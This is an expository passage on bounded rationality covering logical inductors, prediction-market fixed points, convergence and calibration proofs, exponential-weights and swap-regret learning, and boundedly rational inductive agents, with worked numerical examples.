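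At those prices, the firm can trade in a sentence only by buying at $1 or selling at $0, since any other trade would move the price. A share is always worth between $0 and $1, so the firm can't gain from either trade in any world. For example, if the firm would buy 0.6 − p shares of a sentence at price p, the fixed point is 0.6, where it doesn't trade. If it would buy 1.5 − p shares, the fixed point is 1, where it buys half a share at $1 per share.

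Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a way to compute the fixed point, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Over all days, these gains add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. The firm therefore doesn't exploit the prices, and neither does any efficient trader.

### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for the running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. Even with only 30 sentences and prices to the nearest cent, there are about 10⁶⁰ price lists to try, and checking one can involve about a billion assignments of truth values. The firm soon trades in far more than 30 sentences, and the prices have to become more precise every day.

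A cleverer search could reduce the computing time, but no logical inductor for a theory that can describe computations can run in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could compute today's price for the sentence "my price today is below $0.50" before placing its order. It would then buy one share if the price was below $0.50 and sell one otherwise. The continuity rule doesn't exclude this trader, because it submits a fixed order that doesn't vary with the price. It would win at least $0.50 each time, and by waiting for each bet to be settled before making the next, it would never risk more than $1. This is Putnam's diagonal argument applied to trades instead of forecasts. As with the predictors in the earlier section, the reasoner needs more computing time than the rivals it has to withstand.

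The time limit on the traders is adjustable. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as O(n²), would produce a less intelligent inductor that runs faster.

### Why the prices converge

Most properties of logical inductors are proved by showing that if the prices lacked the property, some efficient trader could exploit them. The proof that the price of every sentence converges is one example.

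Suppose the price of some sentence never settles. Then there are fractions p and ε such that the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days and above p + ε on infinitely many others. Consider a trader that always holds between zero and one share. It starts buying when the price falls below p − ε/2, and buys enough to hold a full share when the price is at or below p − ε. It starts selling when the price rises above p + ε/2, and sells everything when the price is at or above p + ε. In each case, the amount traded rises smoothly between the first threshold and the second, as the continuity rule requires.

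Every fraction of a share that the trader buys costs at least ε/2 per share less than p, and every fraction it sells brings in at least ε/2 per share more than p. If V is the total number of shares it has bought and sold so far, and H is the number it holds, its cash is therefore at least

Vε/2 − pH.

The holding H is never more than 1, so the trader's cash is never below −p. Its shares can't have negative value, so its net worth is never below −p in any world. But H rises to 1 and falls back to 0 infinitely often, so V and the trader's net worth both grow without limit. This contradicts the criterion, so the price must converge.

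For example, suppose a price alternates between $0.35 and $0.65. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the trader buys a share at $0.35, sells it at $0.65 and gains $0.30 per cycle. It doesn't need to predict the swings, because p and ε are constants in its program, and the list of traders includes every program with such constants. Holding at most one share limits the trader's possible losses. A trader that bought ten shares in the first cycle, a hundred in the second and so on would also profit from each cycle, but it would not count as exploiting the prices, because its possible losses would have no limit.

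Similar traders force the limiting prices to be coherent. If a theorem's price settled at $0.90, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain $0.10 a day by buying one share daily. If two sentences exclude each other, and the price of "one or the other" settled below the sum of their prices, a trader could profit by buying "one or the other" and selling the two sentences separately. A logical inductor therefore satisfies the full Dutch book standard in the limit.

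### Learning patterns before they are proved

A reasoner can easily end up certain of all the theorems and nothing else by pricing every sentence at zero and raising the price to $1 when a proof arrives. The more interesting results about logical induction concern the price of the nth sentence in a sequence on day n, which may be long before that sentence is proved.

Suppose every sentence in a series is a theorem, and a trader can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 1, however long the proofs are. For example, consider a very slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although nobody can prove this in general. Running the program on n proves it for that n, but may take until long after day n. Even so, the logical inductor's price on day n for the claim that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2 approaches $1 as n grows.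 If the price kept falling below $0.95, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof, and gain at least $0.05, never risking more than $1.

The inductor also learns how sentences are related. In the same example, its prices for "the nth output is 0", "the nth output is 1" and "the nth output is 2" add up to nearly $1 on day n, even if the inductor can't tell which is true. This answers the objection that a reasoner that is coherent only in the limit may be certain of contradictory claims until it can run the program.

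Some series have no pattern that a trader could use. Garrabrant and colleagues take as their example the decimal digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no trader could calculate these digits. The full sequence of digits would not work, because a program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so the inductor learns it by day n. They call a series of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences converges to p in every infinite subseries selected by an efficient, continuous function of the prices. The price of the nth sentence on day n then converges to p. If the Ackermann digits are pseudorandom in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" converges to $0.10.

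This theorem goes further than Hacking's proposal, which allowed any probability before a proof, and Wald's criterion. A forecaster who gives every remote binary digit a 0.9 chance of being a 1 is admissible under Wald's criterion, but a trader could sell one share at $0.90, wait for the digit and repeat. If half the digits are 1s, the trader gains $0.40 per share on average.

### Calibration and self-trust

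Forecasters are well calibrated if about 80 percent of the statements they consider 80 percent likely turn out to be true. For logical inductors, the theorem concerns any efficiently listed series of decidable sentences whose day-n prices fall between two numbers a and b infinitely often. If the proportion of truths among the sentences priced in that range converges, it converges to a number from a to b. If it doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to some number in that range infinitely often. (The exact statement gives less weight to prices near the edges of the range.)

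The second case can look very bad in practice. Suppose a series consists of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, and the sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on a different unpredictable digit of pi. A price of $0.50 is right for each sentence. But if the fourth block is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and the reasoner has priced all of them at $0.50. The proportion of true sentences keeps swinging as the blocks grow. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that average bias does go to zero on subseries where an efficient program can find out whether each sentence is true before the reasoner must price the next.

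Logical inductors can also assign accurate prices to sentences about their own prices. For the series of sentences "my price on day n is below $0.80", the day-n price converges to $0.80. It gets so close to $0.80 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

A logical inductor's current prices also reflect the prices it expects to set later. For any efficiently listed series of sentences, as n grows, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches the price that the inductor expects, on day n, for that sentence on a later day f(n). In the conditional version, the probability of a sentence, given that its later price will be above p, is roughly p or more. For example, an inductor that now doubts a conjecture would still give it a probability of about 0.95 or more, conditional on the conjecture's later price being above $0.95.

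The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a condition that takes effect gradually just above p, because a sharp cutoff would make the theorem false. For example, the sentence "my price on day f(n) will be below $0.50" is certainly false if its price that day is $0.50 or more. On that supposition, the inductor therefore prices the sentence near $0, not at the $0.50 or more that trust in its later price would require.

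### Every logical inductor as a prediction market

The algorithm sets prices by simulating a market. Other logical inductors might work quite differently, but a later result shows that their prices are always those of some prediction market in which every efficient trader takes part.

Any prices that no efficient trader exploits are also the clearing prices of some market. That market contains all the efficient traders, with limited budgets, and one more participant who takes the opposite side of all their trades. Every purchase then has a matching sale, so the market clears at the given prices unless the extra participant runs out of money. Its losses are the other traders' gains, and each trader's gains have an upper limit because none of them exploits the prices. If we scale down the traders with the highest limits, the total is also finite, so a large enough finite budget keeps the extra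 participant solvent.

Conversely, if a market clears and its participants' budgets add up to a finite sum, no participant can win more than the others have to lose, so none of them can exploit the market's prices.

This resembles the complete class theorem, which matches every admissible rule with a prior. Here, every unexploitable sequence of prices is matched with a market. Taylor's objection to that theorem applies even more strongly here, because we construct the extra participant from the other traders' orders. It takes the opposite side of those orders at any price, so the market would clear at many other prices too. The market is therefore consistent with the inductor's prices but doesn't explain why the inductor set those prices rather than others.

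### Markets that dominate traders

Logic plays a fairly small part in the construction, and Vanessa Kosoy's version removes it altogether. The possible outcomes can be infinite sequences of bits or of real numbers, or truth assignments, as long as they form a compact space (roughly, one in which every infinite sequence of points has a subsequence that converges within the space). A shrinking sequence of closed sets of outcomes replaces the list of theorems. Each day has a probability distribution over the remaining outcomes, and a trader buys a payoff that depends on the outcome, at a price equal to its expected value under that distribution.

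Kosoy says that a market dominates a trader if the trader's plausible net worth either has an upper limit or has no lower limit. In other words, the market dominates every trader that does not exploit it. This differs considerably from dominance in the bread table. Suppose a trader buys a share in heads at $0.50 on every toss in an endless series. Its possible gains and possible losses are both unlimited, so the market dominates it by this definition, even if every toss lands heads and the trader becomes enormously rich.

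Kosoy proves that for any countable family of traders, some market dominates all of them. The proof follows the same steps as before but uses a more general fixed-point theorem. Each day's prices form a probability distribution, so they are coherent every day, not only in the limit. But the theorem doesn't account for computing time, so it guarantees that such prices exist without giving a feasible way to find them.

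The more general version is useful for learning from incomplete hypotheses. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no known rule. Each hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture assigns a probability to every bit, so to learn this pattern the mixture needs a hypothesis that also includes some guess about the other bits. A trader can bet only on the repeated bits, and a market that dominates this trader can't keep mispricing them.

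### Whether the guarantees say anything about finite times

Critics have mostly objected that the guarantees are asymptotic. Listing every fraction and testing each one will also eventually approximate the solution of an equation, but it is a poor method. At any given time, only finitely many traders have joined the trading firm, so the criterion alone doesn't determine which patterns the reasoner has learned by then.

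Part of the problem is unavoidable. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that no logical inductor for a theory that can describe computations has a computable rate of convergence. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every ε > 0, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above 1 − ε if it were a theorem. We could then decide whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a value of ε and a day after the computed one on which the price was at or below 1 − ε. One search would always succeed, because the limiting price of a non-theorem is below 1. But no algorithm can decide what is provable in such a theory.

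Defenders reply that Bayesian learning has a similar weakness. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a million days, no evidence from those days can distinguish them. Defenders take the theorem to show that one method can have all these properties, and think faster methods for narrower problems may follow. They also point out that an algorithm that stops adding traders after the thousandth keeps its guarantee against the first thousand. However, almost all of the theorems above no longer hold for that algorithm, because they rely on having every efficient trader in the market.

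The construction also limits each trader's winnings. The firm never gains more than $1, and it loses at most $2 on its other members, so the kth trader can win at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars with a budget of b dollars. With a budget of $1, the limit is $6,144 for the tenth trader and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth.

That is stricter than it looks, because a trader can reinvest its winnings. One that doubled its money on every bet would reach the hundredth trader's limit after about 100 bets, so the reasoner can't make more than about 100 mistakes of that kind. The order of the traders still matters a great deal. There are about 2¹⁰⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, so a simple and useful trader may come very late in the list. Solomonoff's remedy would be to weight traders by program length, which would let a 100-bit program correct the prices after roughly 100 doublings instead of 2¹⁰⁰.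 This seems an improvement, but the algorithm would still be unusable because nobody can run all the shorter programs.

### What the limiting beliefs are like

A logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that its axioms neither prove nor refute. If the price of such a sentence fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share below $0.50, another below $0.25, and so on, spending less than $1 in total. No proof would ever exclude the worlds in which the sentence is true, and in those worlds the trader's wealth would grow without limit. The trader would never collect these winnings, so anyone who doubts that uncollectable winnings reveal a fault in the prices has reason to doubt this result too.

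For any computable function f, a logical inductor becomes confident on day n that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols. But it never approaches certainty in the general statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because the axioms don't prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this limitation as unavoidable, citing a proof by Sawin and Demski that no computable method can approach even weakly coherent beliefs, stay open-minded about unproved sentences, and also become certain of every true general statement of this kind.

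The limiting prices also predict ordinary sequences well. If the language contains symbols for a sequence of bits about which the axioms imply nothing, the limiting price of any finite string of those bits is at least a fixed fraction of its probability in Solomonoff's mixture. No such fraction exists in the other direction, so the limiting prices strictly dominate Solomonoff's mixture in the multiplicative sense.

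It is surprising, then, that a reasoner who somehow held these limiting prices from the first day would not be a logical inductor. Putnam's argument suggests why. A trader could build a sequence by always adding whichever bit made the string cheaper, so that the first k bits together cost at most 2⁻ᵏ dollars. It could buy one share in each of these strings for less than $1 in total, and in a world where the bits came out that way, every share would pay. (A trader whose orders must be continuous can't switch abruptly between two bits, so a full proof takes more care.)

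An actual logical inductor avoids this loss because its daily prices are computable. The trader's sequence is then computable too, and the inductor learns it before the strings' prices fall too low. The result is still uncomfortable for a standard of rationality, because the beliefs a reasoner is approaching would fail it. Unpublished work suggests that the problem may not be serious. The constant prices satisfy a weaker criterion, but a single method that satisfies this criterion for every deductive process also appears to satisfy the original one.

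### Difficulties in guiding action

Savage wanted a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking, and logical induction doesn't provide one. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't choose what to think about. It can't concentrate on the one sentence that matters to a decision and stop when the answer is clear enough. It also keeps computing every trader it has admitted, including those with negligible weight, because even a tiny fraction of an unlimited profit is unlimited.

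A more basic problem arises when an agent uses the prices to compare its options. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, and estimates each option's value from the conditional probability of the payoff given the choice. If the price of "I take the ten" is $0.001 and the price of "I take the ten and receive $10" is $0.0001, the conditional probability of receiving $10 is 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1. If it would otherwise receive nothing, the agent values the ten at $1 and takes the five.

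The two sentences should have the same price, since anyone who takes the ten receives $10. But the criterion requires only that the difference between their prices go to zero, which it does if both prices go to zero, whatever their ratio. A trader that exploits the difference can gain at most $0.0009 per share here, and that amount shrinks as the agent becomes more certain that it will take the five. A bet on what would happen if the agent took the ten is called off whenever the agent doesn't take it, so a trader that is wrong about the ten never loses money on the bet.

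The theorems about conditional probabilities guarantee that a logical inductor's prices remain those of a logical inductor after conditioning on sentences consistent with its axioms. They don't apply if the agent is a known program that takes the five, because "I take the ten" is then refutable from those axioms.

Whether the agent makes this mistake can depend on which traders come early in the list. One recent proposal treats this as a model of preference, in which the order of the traders gives the agent a lasting tendency to choose some things over others. That may describe an agent's habits, but it does little to help an agent that prefers ten dollars to five. Such an agent would have to take the ten occasionally to find out what happens, as the boundedly rational inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues do when a hypothesis predicts a higher reward than they expect.

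## Regret against a set of experts

An agent that relies on a logical inductor's prices can keep taking $5 when it could have $10. A regret criterion measures this mistake directly by comparing what the agent received with what each expert on a list would have received in the same rounds. An expert is any rule that recommends a choice in every round, such as "always take the $10". After 1,000 rounds of taking $5, the agent is $5,000 behind that expert.

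A reasoner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the expert that did best in hindsight. A method is Hannan consistent if, for any sequence of losses, its average regret per round is at most zero in the limit. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea of regret to Savage's 1951 review of Wald's work, which compared each action with the best action in the same state. In 1957 James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games and designed a method whose average regret goes to zero.

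Regret can be calculated without a list of possible worlds, because it compares methods only on the losses that actually occurred. One reasoner that met Wald's criterion forecasts a 0.9 chance of a 1 for each of a million remote binary digits of pi. If half the digits are 1s, its total squared error is 160,000 higher than that of an expert that always says 0.5, so its regret is at least 160,000.

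### The exponential-weights algorithm

The standard method for keeping regret low is exponential weights, also known as Hedge. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, a textbook, (2019) sets it out in a few steps:

1. Give each of the N experts a weight of 1.
2. Pick an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follow its advice.
3. Observe every expert's loss, a number from 0 to 1, and multiply the expert's weight by e to the power −η × loss.
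4. Return to step 2 for the next round.

The number η is the learning rate. If it is too small, the algorithm is slow to abandon bad experts, and if it is too large, the algorithm overreacts to chance.

The proof of the regret bound follows the total weight W, which starts at N. Let L be the best expert's total loss and M the algorithm's total expected loss. The best expert's final weight is e to the power −ηL, so W ends at least that high. In each round, W shrinks by a factor equal to the average of e to the power −η × loss, taken over the algorithm's current probabilities. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that this factor is at most e to the power −ηm + η²/8, where m is the algorithm's expected loss in that round. After T rounds, W is therefore at most N times e to the power −ηM + η²T/8. Taking logarithms of the two limits on W and rearranging gives

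M − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at η = √(8 ln N / T). The expected regret is then at most √((T/2) ln N).

With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136. An expert that has made 50 more errors than another has about a thousandth of the other's weight. Each term of the bound is about 17, so the regret is at most about 34 in total, or 0.034 per round. Over 100,000 rounds, with η adjusted to match, the bound is about 339 in total but 0.0034 per round.

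Hannan consistency requires a learning rate that falls over time, because with a fixed rate η the second term allows an average regret of η/8 per round forever. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves that a rate of √(4 ln N / t) in round t keeps regret to at most √(T ln N) for every T. In the example, not knowing the number of rounds in advance raises the limit on regret from 34 to 48.

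No method can do much better in general. Suppose a separate fair coin flip determines whether each expert's loss in each round is 0 or 1. Every method then has an expected loss of T/2. But over 1,000 rounds, the best of 10 experts will make about 24 fewer errors than the expected 500 by luck alone. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that for large numbers of experts and rounds, this advantage approaches the upper limit √((T/2) ln N). So a reasoner can have substantial regret without making a mistake, and only regret that keeps growing in proportion to T suggests one.

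### What the guarantee costs

The algorithm suits bounded reasoners because it doesn't assume that any expert is right, or that the losses come from any probability distribution. The weights resemble a prior, and they behave exactly like one when the experts forecast probabilities, the loss is log loss and η is 1. Step 3 then multiplies each weight by the probability that the expert gave to what happened, so the update follows Bayes' theorem and the result is the kind of mixture that Solomonoff used. But the bound above holds even if every expert is badly wrong, because it only guarantees doing nearly as well as the best of them.

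Apart from running the experts, the algorithm does only one multiplication per expert per round and some addition. Going from 10 experts to a million raises the regret limit over 1,000 rounds only from 34 to 83, but multiplies the computing time by about 100,000. A reasoner with a fixed amount of time can therefore compete only with experts that each use a small part of it. The logical inductor and the predictors that dominate faster rivals have the same limitation.

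The reasoner must also observe what every expert would have lost. If it sees only the loss from the action it took, it can estimate the experts' losses by dividing that loss by the probability it gave to that action. With K actions, N experts and T rounds, the limit on expected regret then becomes √(2KT ln N), which is about 215 for 10 actions, 10 experts and 1,000 rounds.

Regret also compares the agent with each expert on the sequence of losses the agent faced. An agent that has jumped into a pit where every action earns nothing therefore adds no further regret, because every expert would earn nothing there too. In a Newcomb-type problem described in the next section, minimising regret also minimises reward.

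### Why the reasoner has to randomise

Suppose a reasoner uses a deterministic rule to choose between two experts, and an adversary knows the rule. In each round, the adversary gives a loss of 1 to the expert the reasoner is about to choose and 0 to the other. After T rounds, the reasoner has lost T, and so have the two experts combined. The better expert has therefore lost at most T/2, so the reasoner's regret is at least T/2, or 0.5 per round. With N experts, the best has lost at most T/N, so the reasoner does even worse by comparison. Putnam's argument against computable predictors uses the same construction.

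Randomising prevents this if the adversary must set the losses before the reasoner draws an expert. The adversary may know the probabilities, but can no longer ensure that the loss falls on the chosen expert. If both experts have probability 0.5, the reasoner expects to lose 0.5 in such a round instead of 1. Geometrically, randomising adds all the points between the experts to the reasoner's options, as it filled in the risk set in Wald's theorem.

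A forecaster who can report intermediate values may not need to randomise. In a game that Orabona describes, a player guesses a number between 0 and 1, an adversary reveals the actual number, and the player's loss is the squared difference. If the player always guesses the average of the numbers revealed so far, their regret relative to the best single guess in hindsight is at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, or about 32 after 1,000 rounds and 59 after a million. This holds even if the adversary chooses each number after seeing the guess. The average moves by at most about 1/t in round t, so the player's guess is never far from the best single guess up to that point.

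### Swap regret

A reasoner can beat every expert on its list and still make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a commuter took route A on 50 days and route B on another 50. The travel times in minutes were:

| | Days she took A | Days she took B |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 40 | 60 |
| Route B | 60 | 40 |
| Route C | 30 | 60 |

She spent 4,000 minutes travelling. She would have spent 5,000 minutes if she had always taken A or always taken B, and 4,500 if she had always taken C, so she has no regret about any fixed route. But if she had taken C whenever she took A, she would have spent 3,500 minutes.

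Her swap regret is therefore 500 minutes. In general, swap regret is the most a reasoner could have saved by replacing each action, every time it occurred, with some fixed action (possibly the same one). This non-dominance criterion compares the reasoner with altered versions of itself. The comparison suits bounded reasoners well, because a rival that copies the commuter, except for taking C whenever she takes A, needs almost no more computation than she does.

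Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour gave an algorithm in 2007 whose swap regret grows only about as fast as √(kT) over T rounds with k actions. According to *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026), low swap regret also limits how much an opponent can extract from the reasoner through manipulation, even if the opponent knows the algorithm.

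### Calibration as low swap regret

Relabelling also applies to forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gave a 0.3 chance of rain on 100 days and it rained on 50 of them. The total squared error for those days is 29. Replacing each 0.3 with 0.5 would have reduced it to 25. No relabelling would reduce the error if it had rained on 30 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.3, and the same match held for every other forecast. So under squared error, a forecaster has no swap regret exactly when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

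People who act on calibrated forecasts also have no swap regret. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 4. If the forecast chance of rain is 0.3 on each of 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them, the total loss is 100 from always carrying the umbrella and 120 from always leaving it at home. Someone acting on the forecast would carry the umbrella, which was the better choice for those days. Someone who loses only 2 by getting wet would leave it at home, which was better for them because their total loss was 60. In 1997 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that if players in a repeated game respond to calibrated forecasts, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by replacing one move with another every time it comes up.

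A calibrated forecaster can still miss a simple pattern. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always gives a 0.5 chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but has a squared error of 0.25 every day, while an expert that detects the alternation has none. Requiring low regret against a list that includes such an expert rules out this forecaster, but requiring low swap regret does not.

A deterministic forecaster can't guarantee calibration. An adversary can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5, and all errors at the same forecast value are in the same direction, so they don't cancel. The usual measure of calibration error sums, over all forecast values, the gap between the expected and actual number of rainy days. Over T days, this adversary forces an error of at least T/2.

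Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomising forecaster can keep the expected error over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3), which is about 10,000 in a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. No one improved the exponent for over two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount in 2025. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, then obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.6629. Their proof shows that a suitable forecaster exists but doesn't provide an efficient one. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method with an exponent below 2/3. The best known lower bound has an exponent of about 0.544, so the true rate is still unknown.

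Part of the difficulty comes from treating 0.5 and 0.500001 as unrelated forecasts. If half the outcomes are 1s, always forecasting 0.5 gives no calibration error, but adding a different tiny amount to each forecast makes the error proportional to T. Smooth calibration error avoids this by letting errors at nearby forecasts offset one another. In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, Ji and Gu (2026) proved that the lowest achievable smooth calibration error is of order √T. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra developed some of the proof ideas under their guidance.

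Fair coin tosses don't force an error of this size, because a forecaster can cancel past errors by shading later forecasts slightly. Ji and Gu's adversary counters this by keeping a running total of outcomes minus forecasts and biasing the next coin in the direction of that total. If the total reaches √T/3 in either direction, the adversary repeats one outcome until the end so that the forecaster can't reduce the total. To stay below that threshold, the forecaster must exaggerate the coin's bias, which adds calibration error because its high forecasts are too high and its low forecasts too low.

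A forecaster no longer needs to randomise if small differences count for little in the measure of calibration. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic method by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that stays close to perfect calibration on every sequence. Over T rounds, its forecasts would have to change by a total of at most 2√T + 1 to become perfectly calibrated, which is 2,001 for a million rounds. Requiring continuity also removed the adversary's advantage in logical induction. But smooth calibration gives weaker protection to someone who switches actions abruptly at a particular forecast.

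### One forecast for many decision-makers

Full calibration becomes impractical when a forecast consists of many numbers. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites results showing that in high dimensions, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with a power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Rivkin and colleagues require only that everyone who acts on the forecast have low swap regret, even though the forecaster doesn't know what they want.

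Suppose the forecast is a pair of numbers, such as the traffic on two roads. For an agent whose payoffs depend linearly on the outcome, the forecasts for which a particular action is best form a polygon. The agent's swap regret is low if, within each polygon, the forecasts match the outcomes on average. The forecaster can't check the polygons of unknown agents, but every polygon can be divided into triangles, and the polygons of an agent with k actions divide into only about k triangles in all. So the forecaster keeps the average error small on every triangle whose corners lie on a fine grid.

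This takes polynomial time, and every agent's swap regret grows roughly as √(kT), nearly the rate that Blum and Mansour achieved for a single agent. The previous method had regret of about kT^(5/8) and took exponential time. For forecasts with d numbers, Rivkin and colleagues give a bound of about d√(kT), but their algorithm is much slower and requires an upper bound on k in advance.

Like the time limit on traders in logical induction, the number of actions, k, restricts the rivals to ones that a forecaster can satisfy. Rivkin and colleagues argue that some such restriction is probably unavoidable when forecasting more than one number. A good bound that didn't depend on k would imply a major advance on calibration.

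### When answers arrive too late

The bounds so far assume that the reasoner learns each outcome before making the next choice. But a reasoner predicting computations too large to run may wait longer and longer for the answers. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows that even an optimal predictor can then do badly when judged by regret.

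Their example resembles the blocks of sentences that disrupt a logical inductor's calibration. One fair coin toss decides the first round, a second decides the next 10, a third the next 100, and so on. Forecasters must predict all the rounds a toss decides before they learn how it landed. The best forecast is always 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 per round. The experts also include two gamblers, one always certain of heads and the other of tails.

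After four coins, there have been 1,111 rounds, and the optimal forecaster has lost about 278. If the fourth coin landed heads, the first gambler has lost at most 111. If it landed tails, the same is true of the second gambler. The optimal forecaster's regret is therefore at least 15 percent of the number of rounds, and it remains so after every later coin. No other forecaster can be consistent, because it would have to favour the correct side of every new coin. The reasoner could give less weight to later rounds, but blocks that grow fast enough would defeat any fixed schedule of weights.

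Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's remedy, an algorithm called EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a sparse series of predictions, each made after the forecasters have learned the previous answer. In the example, this leaves at most one prediction per coin. Over 20 coins, the optimal forecaster loses 5, while each gambler loses 10 on average. EvOp follows the forecaster whose worst score against any rival is lowest, after an adjustment for the forecasters' places in the list. If some forecaster in the list is optimal on a series of questions, EvOp's predictions on that series converge to the optimal ones.

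The guarantee is very weak in practice. Twenty coins take about 10¹⁹ rounds in this environment, and EvOp has no guarantee when every available forecaster is imperfect. Logical induction rules out the gamblers in a different way, because a trader that copied one of them could lose an unlimited amount.

### Options that nobody takes

Savage's original rule applies to a single decision and recommends the option whose largest regret in any state is smallest. Critics object that the choice can depend on an option that nobody takes. For example, suppose the baker offers Suppes's bread distributor only 800 or 900 loaves. Ordering 800 earns $19.00 in rain and $24.00 in dry weather, and ordering 900 earns $17.00 in rain and $26.50 in dry weather. The largest regret is $2.50 for 800 loaves and $2.00 for 900, so the distributor orders 900.

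Now the baker also offers 700 loaves, which earn $21.00 in either weather:

| | Regret in rain | Regret in dry weather | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 loaves | $0.00 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 800 loaves | $2.00 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 900 loaves | $4.00 | $0.00 | $4.00 |

The distributor now orders 800 loaves. Adding the third option has reversed their choice between the other two, even though it gives no information about the weather and they don't choose it. If the distributor randomises, adding the option still lowers the probability that they order 900 loaves under the rule from 5/9 to 1/9. Someone who maximises expected payoff under a fixed prior never reverses a choice in this way.

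A defender can reply that the rule is for people who have no prior, and that the offer of 700 loaves is relevant because it changes how much a person could have earned in rain. This is a reasonable account of regret, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A bounded reasoner's options are often just the ones it happened to think of, and thinking of a poor option and rejecting it should not change what it does.

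The objection is much weaker against Hannan consistency. Adding an eleventh expert to the earlier example raises the regret limit over 1,000 rounds from 33.9 to 34.6. The new expert may affect individual choices, but the reasoner's average regret against each of the original ten must still approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

### Regret and admissibility in games on graphs

Minimising regret need not conflict with admissibility. Cadilhac, Pérez and van den Bogaard (2018), in *The Impatient May Use Limited Optimism to Minimize Regret*, study endless games on a graph of points and arrows. At each point, either the agent or the environment chooses which arrow to follow. Each arrow has a payoff for the agent, and the payoff at step n is multiplied by λⁿ, where λ is between 0 and 1. A strategy's regret is the most it could fall short of the best the agent could have earned against the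 same behaviour by the environment.

Some admissible strategies in these games have more than the minimal regret, and some strategies with minimal regret are dominated. But a strategy never has more regret than one it dominates, since it always earns at least as much. Cadilhac and colleagues also prove that for every strategy, some admissible strategy does at least as well whatever the environment does. So if a strategy has minimal regret, some admissible strategy does too.

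They also describe such strategies explicitly. The agent begins by acting as though the environment will help, then switches to the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff once the discounted gap between the best and worst cases is no larger than the game's minimal regret. For example, if the gap before discounting is 10, λ is 0.9 and the minimal regret is 4, the agent switches at step 9, when the gap has shrunk to about 3.9. However, their algorithm for finding the minimal regret may take exponential time, though it needs only polynomial memory.

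Discounting matters here, as an undiscounted game in *Beyond admissibility* (Basset, Jecker and colleagues, 2018) illustrates. An agent can take a payoff of 1 or ask for help. If the environment helps, the agent gets 2, and otherwise it faces the same choice again. An agent that asks forever without getting help receives 0. For every n, asking at most n + 1 times before taking the 1 dominates asking at most n times, so the only admissible strategy is to ask forever. Yet that strategy dominates none of the others and is the only one that can end with 0. Minimising regret doesn't narrow the choice, because every strategy in this game has a regret of 1.

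## Boundedly rational inductive agents

To calculate regret, we need to know what an agent would have received from options it didn't take. The agent often can't observe this, and if its environment predicts its choices and responds to them, it may not be clear what "would have received" means. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore define rationality using only the rewards an agent actually receives. They compare the agent with a list of hypotheses, which are like experts except that each recommendation comes with a promised reward. The agent has to test hypotheses that promise more than it expects to get, and may keep ignoring one only if the rewards in those tests fall short of what was promised.

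### Promises and tests

In each round, the agent faces a finite list of options. It chooses one, estimates its reward as a number from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. A hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward for each round. The list of hypotheses can contain any that the agent is willing to consider, such as all those computable in O(g(t)) time in round t, for some function g.

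A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) meets two conditions. The first is that it does not overestimate its rewards, meaning that its estimates minus its rewards average at most zero in the limit.

The second condition is that the agent covers every hypothesis on the list. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis's promise is higher than the agent's estimate. It tests a hypothesis by taking the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum of the reward minus the promise over all tests so far. The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely often, or if the record at the rounds of rejection goes to minus infinity.

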